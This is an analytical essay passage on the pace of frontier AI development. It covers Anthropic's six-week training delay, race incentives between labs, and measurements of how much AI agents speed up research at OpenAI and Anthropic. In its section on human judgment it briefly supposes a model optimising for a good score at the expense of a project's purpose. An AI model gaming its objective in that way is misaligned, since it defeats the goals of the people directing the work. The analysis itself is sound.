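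Critics doubt Anthropic's strategy or its motives. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned but still did not delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Albergotti (2025), however, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the fears of Amodei and his colleagues were sincere.

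People at an AI company could be sincere and still reason badly about it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can talk themselves into convenient beliefs, but he thinks this is harder when the danger is concrete and close. The Hugging Face attack was that kind of danger. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But he was reacting to something that had already gone wrong, whereas Bostrom hopes better reasoners would act before the first serious failure.

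The people who run AI companies are also a biased sample. People who find the risk unacceptable are less likely to found one, and some who work at one leave. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. His departure may be a better example of what careful reasoning leads to, but the company can replace him.

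Restraint is fragile even when nearly everyone reasons well, because a single group's error is enough to end it. Suppose that building AGI would be a mistake, that ten groups are able to do it, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If better reasoning halves each group's chance of error, that chance falls only to 40%. Each group's error rate would have to fall to about 1% to bring it below 10%.

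### When slowing down alone doesn't pay

Even companies that agree about the danger may not slow down. For example, two companies might compete for a prize worth 100, which they split equally if they go at the same pace. If only one goes fast, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If there is a disaster, both get nothing. The table shows how much each would get on average under a low and a high estimate of the danger (all the numbers are invented).

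| | Both slow | One fast, one slow | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster, low estimate | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Expected value to each | 47.5 | 76.5 for the fast one, 8.5 for the slow one | 37.5 |
| Chance of disaster, high estimate | 5% | 50% | 80% |
| Expected value to each | 47.5 | 45 for the fast one, 5 for the slow one | 10 |

With the low estimate of the danger, each company does better by going fast, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both went slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and clearer thinking about self-interest doesn't solve it. With the high estimate, a company does best by going slowly if it expects its rival to do the same, and by going fast if it doesn't. If better reasoning persuaded both companies that the danger was high, each could slow down without sacrificing its own interests, but it would still need good evidence that the other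 had slowed.

That is why some people care about verification. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs a predictable pace that outsiders can check, not just occasional decisions to slow down. Amodei has invited independent evaluators into Anthropic partly for this reason.

Governments also have to agree. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September. President Trump rejected it, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

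### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, so the delay is a better example of foresight than OpenAI's pause. Anthropic also acted alone, although Amodei had not promised in September that it would. But the announcement came eleven days after the company's shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion from the sale.

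Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a reasonable way to measure what Anthropic might lose to its competitors, but a poor way to estimate how much later dangerous AI will arrive, because both the competitors and Anthropic's own researchers keep working.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay stops one stage of training, while research on better methods continues.

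Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this wait while AI took over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

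Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants a far longer slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei estimates that America's lead over China is no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so no American company could slow progress for that long by holding back on its own.

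## Does human reasoning still matter when AI does the research?

The companies debating how fast to develop AI are also handing more of their research to it. One prediction is that once AI makes coding and running experiments easy, human judgment will limit progress, so better judgment will matter more than it does now. The rival prediction is that AI will overtake people in judgment too, and that improving human reasoning will then stop affecting the pace. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to present it in their favor.

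### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete a research task without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table's figures for technical questions and for training environments come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

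| Task | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The lowest scores are for engineering, the part of research that AI is supposed to be making easy. So the situation the first prediction describes has only partly come about.

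The upward trend may also partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. If they stopped delegating tasks the agents did badly, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. The rate could also fall if growing trust led researchers to delegate harder work. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said it used another AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those were mostly failures, the published rates were too high.

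The September report also shows that people stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of 2026.

### Who had the ideas

An AI model can complete a research task without having come up with the idea behind it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its two latest models. Those who had worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named and said that AI models had only helped to implement them.

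Pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra, released eleven weeks later, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another already had the main idea, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. But for both models, researchers in post-training (the stages after pretraining) and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

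This is weak evidence of a trend because it consists of some researchers' recollections of two models. Credit is also hard to divide when an idea works only after a person or a model suggests a change. People tend to remember their own contribution best, so the answers could understate what Codex did.

Some of the researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", which people have to check closely before scaling anything up. One researcher felt they were better than the agents at picking ideas worth pursuing, but had no confidence that this would last.

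### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

The economists' formula gives a rough idea of what these answers imply. If thinking has a weight of one third and σ = 1, a team that loses 40% of its staff produces 16% less research, and one that loses 30% of its compute produces 21% less. Someone who would accept either loss to keep the agents, but nothing worse, must think the agents raise the team's output by about 19% to 27%. That is a useful gain, but not an explosive one. However, the respondents didn't actually have to give anything up, and a team might manage without some of its staff more easily for three months than for three years.

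Researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, as one would expect if compute were the tighter bottleneck. They were presumably imagining losing colleagues whose work an agent could do, not the person who chooses the experiments. Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

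The agents' work has grown much faster than OpenAI's models have improved. Between May and October, the agents' running time rose from about 4 to about 46 hours per researcher per day. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and use has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of the agents' recent work may not have reached a finished model yet, so progress on the index could still speed up.

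OpenAI was studying itself, which could bias the results in two directions. It sells the agents it was assessing, and it published the November report on the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had a reason to make the agents look capable. But it also wants the public to believe that people are in control, and the report stresses that humans are "still central to AI development". Outsiders can't see the tasks, so they can't check whether the report overstates the agents' abilities or the role of humans.

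### Measuring the speedup

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes a trial that METR ran in spring 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers from large open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Relative to the estimates, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, but the programmers believed AI had made them 20% more productive.

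METR began a follow-up later that year and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The experiment had also become less reliable, because many participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the true speedup was probably larger.

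To measure how fast a whole company is improving its models, which a trial of separate programming tasks can't show, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. Based on Anthropic's capability index, METR found that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks anything from 1.3 to 3 is plausible.

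Anthropic's estimates had been lower. In September it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The figure in the card for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

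METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without it, so the assistance multiplies the company's pace by roughly 1.6. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees guessed that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR regarded these guesses as very weak evidence.

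The two figures don't necessarily conflict. If AI made 41% of a company's research process twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would run 1.6 times as fast. The 2025 trial of programmers also gives good reason to think that the employees were exaggerating.

Before METR could publish the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. In a statement that Chan and Huamani quote, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. METR warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

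A company can also understate how much AI speeds up its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with internal data and concluded that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

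People were still directing the work at Anthropic. According to Infobae, the company says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Every task Anthropic measured had some supervision. METR found that AI helped mainly as an assistant, but saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

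### If judgment becomes the scarce input

The case for the first prediction rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When one part of a process gets faster, the parts that haven't changed take up a larger share of the total time. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human reviewers became the constraint once Claude was writing so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

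Suppose a project takes two days of deciding what to do, six days of coding and two days of waiting for chips. A researcher who decides twice as fast finishes in nine days instead of ten, which makes her 11% faster. If AI agents then cut the coding to half a day, the project takes four and a half days, and deciding twice as fast brings it down to three and a half. That makes her 29% faster, so the same improvement in her thinking now speeds her up by more than twice as much. But however well she thinks, the project will take at least two and a half days unless she finds a way to use less chip time.

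Faster coding also means that more experiments compete for the same chips. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that testing an experimental tool now takes OpenAI's researchers one day instead of several. The agents still struggle to plan experiments, and their work can contain serious mistakes even when it looks finished. Someone who can tell which results deserve a large training run would be more useful with a hundred quick results to choose from than with ten.

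The best evidence that agents lack this kind of judgment comes from a test in which they had to do a whole research project. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes how a Princeton-based team gave leading agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and compute. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

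The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. The AI reviewers they used to criticise their drafts found many of the faults that the human authors later pointed out, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the failure.

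Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and because they had spent months on the same questions, they may have preferred their own approach. But a human researcher who had seen those criticisms and had half her budget left would probably have run another experiment.

In a report quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic describes "perspiration" as "increasingly automated", leaving the inspiration to people. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can give a model good research taste. It also argues that research would keep accelerating even if models lacked such taste, because most progress between major ideas is incremental and each engineer could get far more done. If so, the number of experiments would grow, while human judgment would limit the quality of the ideas.

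### Designing a study and choosing a question

Some kinds of judgment may be easier for AI than others. Hall and Myers (2026) tested this in their own field, political science, in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They gave 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist and Hall's former advisor. Each model then made 15 attempts at proposing a study of cause and effect in American politics.

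AI models and doctoral students then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about something important.

The graders preferred the design of GPT-4's proposals to that of Snyder's only 9% of the time. Other models from that time mostly suggested crude comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that hadn't, which ignore other differences between the states. Almost all the new models from January 2026 onward beat him on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident or rule affects similar people differently. DoNews reported that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design.

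On the choice of question, no OpenAI model won even half of its comparisons, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some less capable models. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder. With 19 models tested, that one result could be luck, especially since Fable 5.2 didn't repeat it.

That result supports the first prediction less strongly than it appears to, because Hall and Myers found that their human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. They suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in political science, or that people value a question partly because a person asked it. Random grading would have given every model about 50%, so the low scores must reflect some shared preference, though perhaps mostly among the AI graders.

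The comparison was also hard on the models, because Snyder's highly cited papers are the successes of a long career, while Hall and Myers entered nearly all of each model's attempts. A fairer test of choosing questions might let a model write a hundred proposals and submit only the one it rates highest. But the models' designs may also have had an advantage, because nobody had to carry them out. A natural experiment can look convincing as a proposal but require records that no state kept.

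In AI research too, Baig and colleagues found that models agreed with researchers' preferences between proposals less often than other researchers did, though the researchers' first judgments barely agreed with each other. Both results point to the difficulty of training AI to choose good questions. AI improves fastest where a company can score its attempts, and nobody has a reliable way to score how good a question is. People may therefore keep an advantage in choosing questions for longer than in designing experiments.

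But no one has shown that people's advantage in choosing research questions is large. If experts can't agree on which questions are good, a company may not lose much by letting AI choose them. It could also have agents try twenty questions instead of asking a person to pick the best two, if each attempt needed few chips.

### If AI has the better judgment

Supporters of the second prediction can point out that the leading models' skill at choosing experiments, as Jaffe and Sherburn measure it, has been doubling every three months. They can also point to ideas AI has found in mathematics that whole fields had missed, and to Hall and Myers's results on design, where models went from nearly always losing to nearly always winning within a few years.

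Once AI is better than people at some kind of judgment, improving people's judgment can quite suddenly become useless. Suppose a researcher picks the better of two ideas 70% of the time and an AI model does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the model is right 79% of the time, so the laboratory should follow it. If training raises the researcher's accuracy to 80%, the model is still right in 69% of their disagreements, so the laboratory should still follow it and the training changes no decisions.

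A person might know when to overrule the model. She may have seen a similar idea fail in a way that nobody wrote down, or notice that the model is optimising for a good score at the expense of the project's purpose. Training people to recognise such cases could remain valuable even after the model's judgment is better than theirs on average. Recognising them is a different skill from having good ideas, and more intelligence wouldn't automatically provide it.

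People could also fall behind AI in choosing experiments while staying ahead in choosing questions. Both predictions would then be partly right, and helping people choose questions would matter more than helping them design experiments. The courses psychologists have tested are mostly about avoiding bias and estimating probabilities, skills that are more useful for interpreting an experiment than for thinking of a new problem.

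### An automated researcher by March 2028

In an autumn 2025 livestream, Altman set targets for OpenAI to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025). He said at the time that the company might totally fail.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met the first target. It defines an "intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet a month later its agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true, since an intern gets direction and doesn't have to succeed every time. Whether OpenAI has met a target therefore depends heavily on how the target is defined,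 and it could announce an automated researcher in March 2028 while people were still choosing most of the problems.

OpenAI says this researcher will work under human supervision. People at the company currently decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). So even if AI took over the research, better human reasoning could still speed up or slow down progress by changing such decisions.

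OpenAI's target leaves very little time to improve human researchers. Suppose a course makes a laboratory's research 10% faster, and AI takes over the relevant judgments in March 2028. If everyone takes the course in January 2027, the laboratory gains about six weeks of progress before then. If designing and testing the course takes another year, the gain falls to about six days. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish three years too late. Even if OpenAI missed its target by a decade, it would still reach it well before a child from an embryo selected today could do research.

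Slow improvements to human reasoning can affect the pace of research only if automation takes far longer than OpenAI expects, perhaps because AI never learns to recognise a question worth asking. In that case, the selected children would join the laboratories at a time when these had plenty of AI agents but lacked good questions for them to work on.
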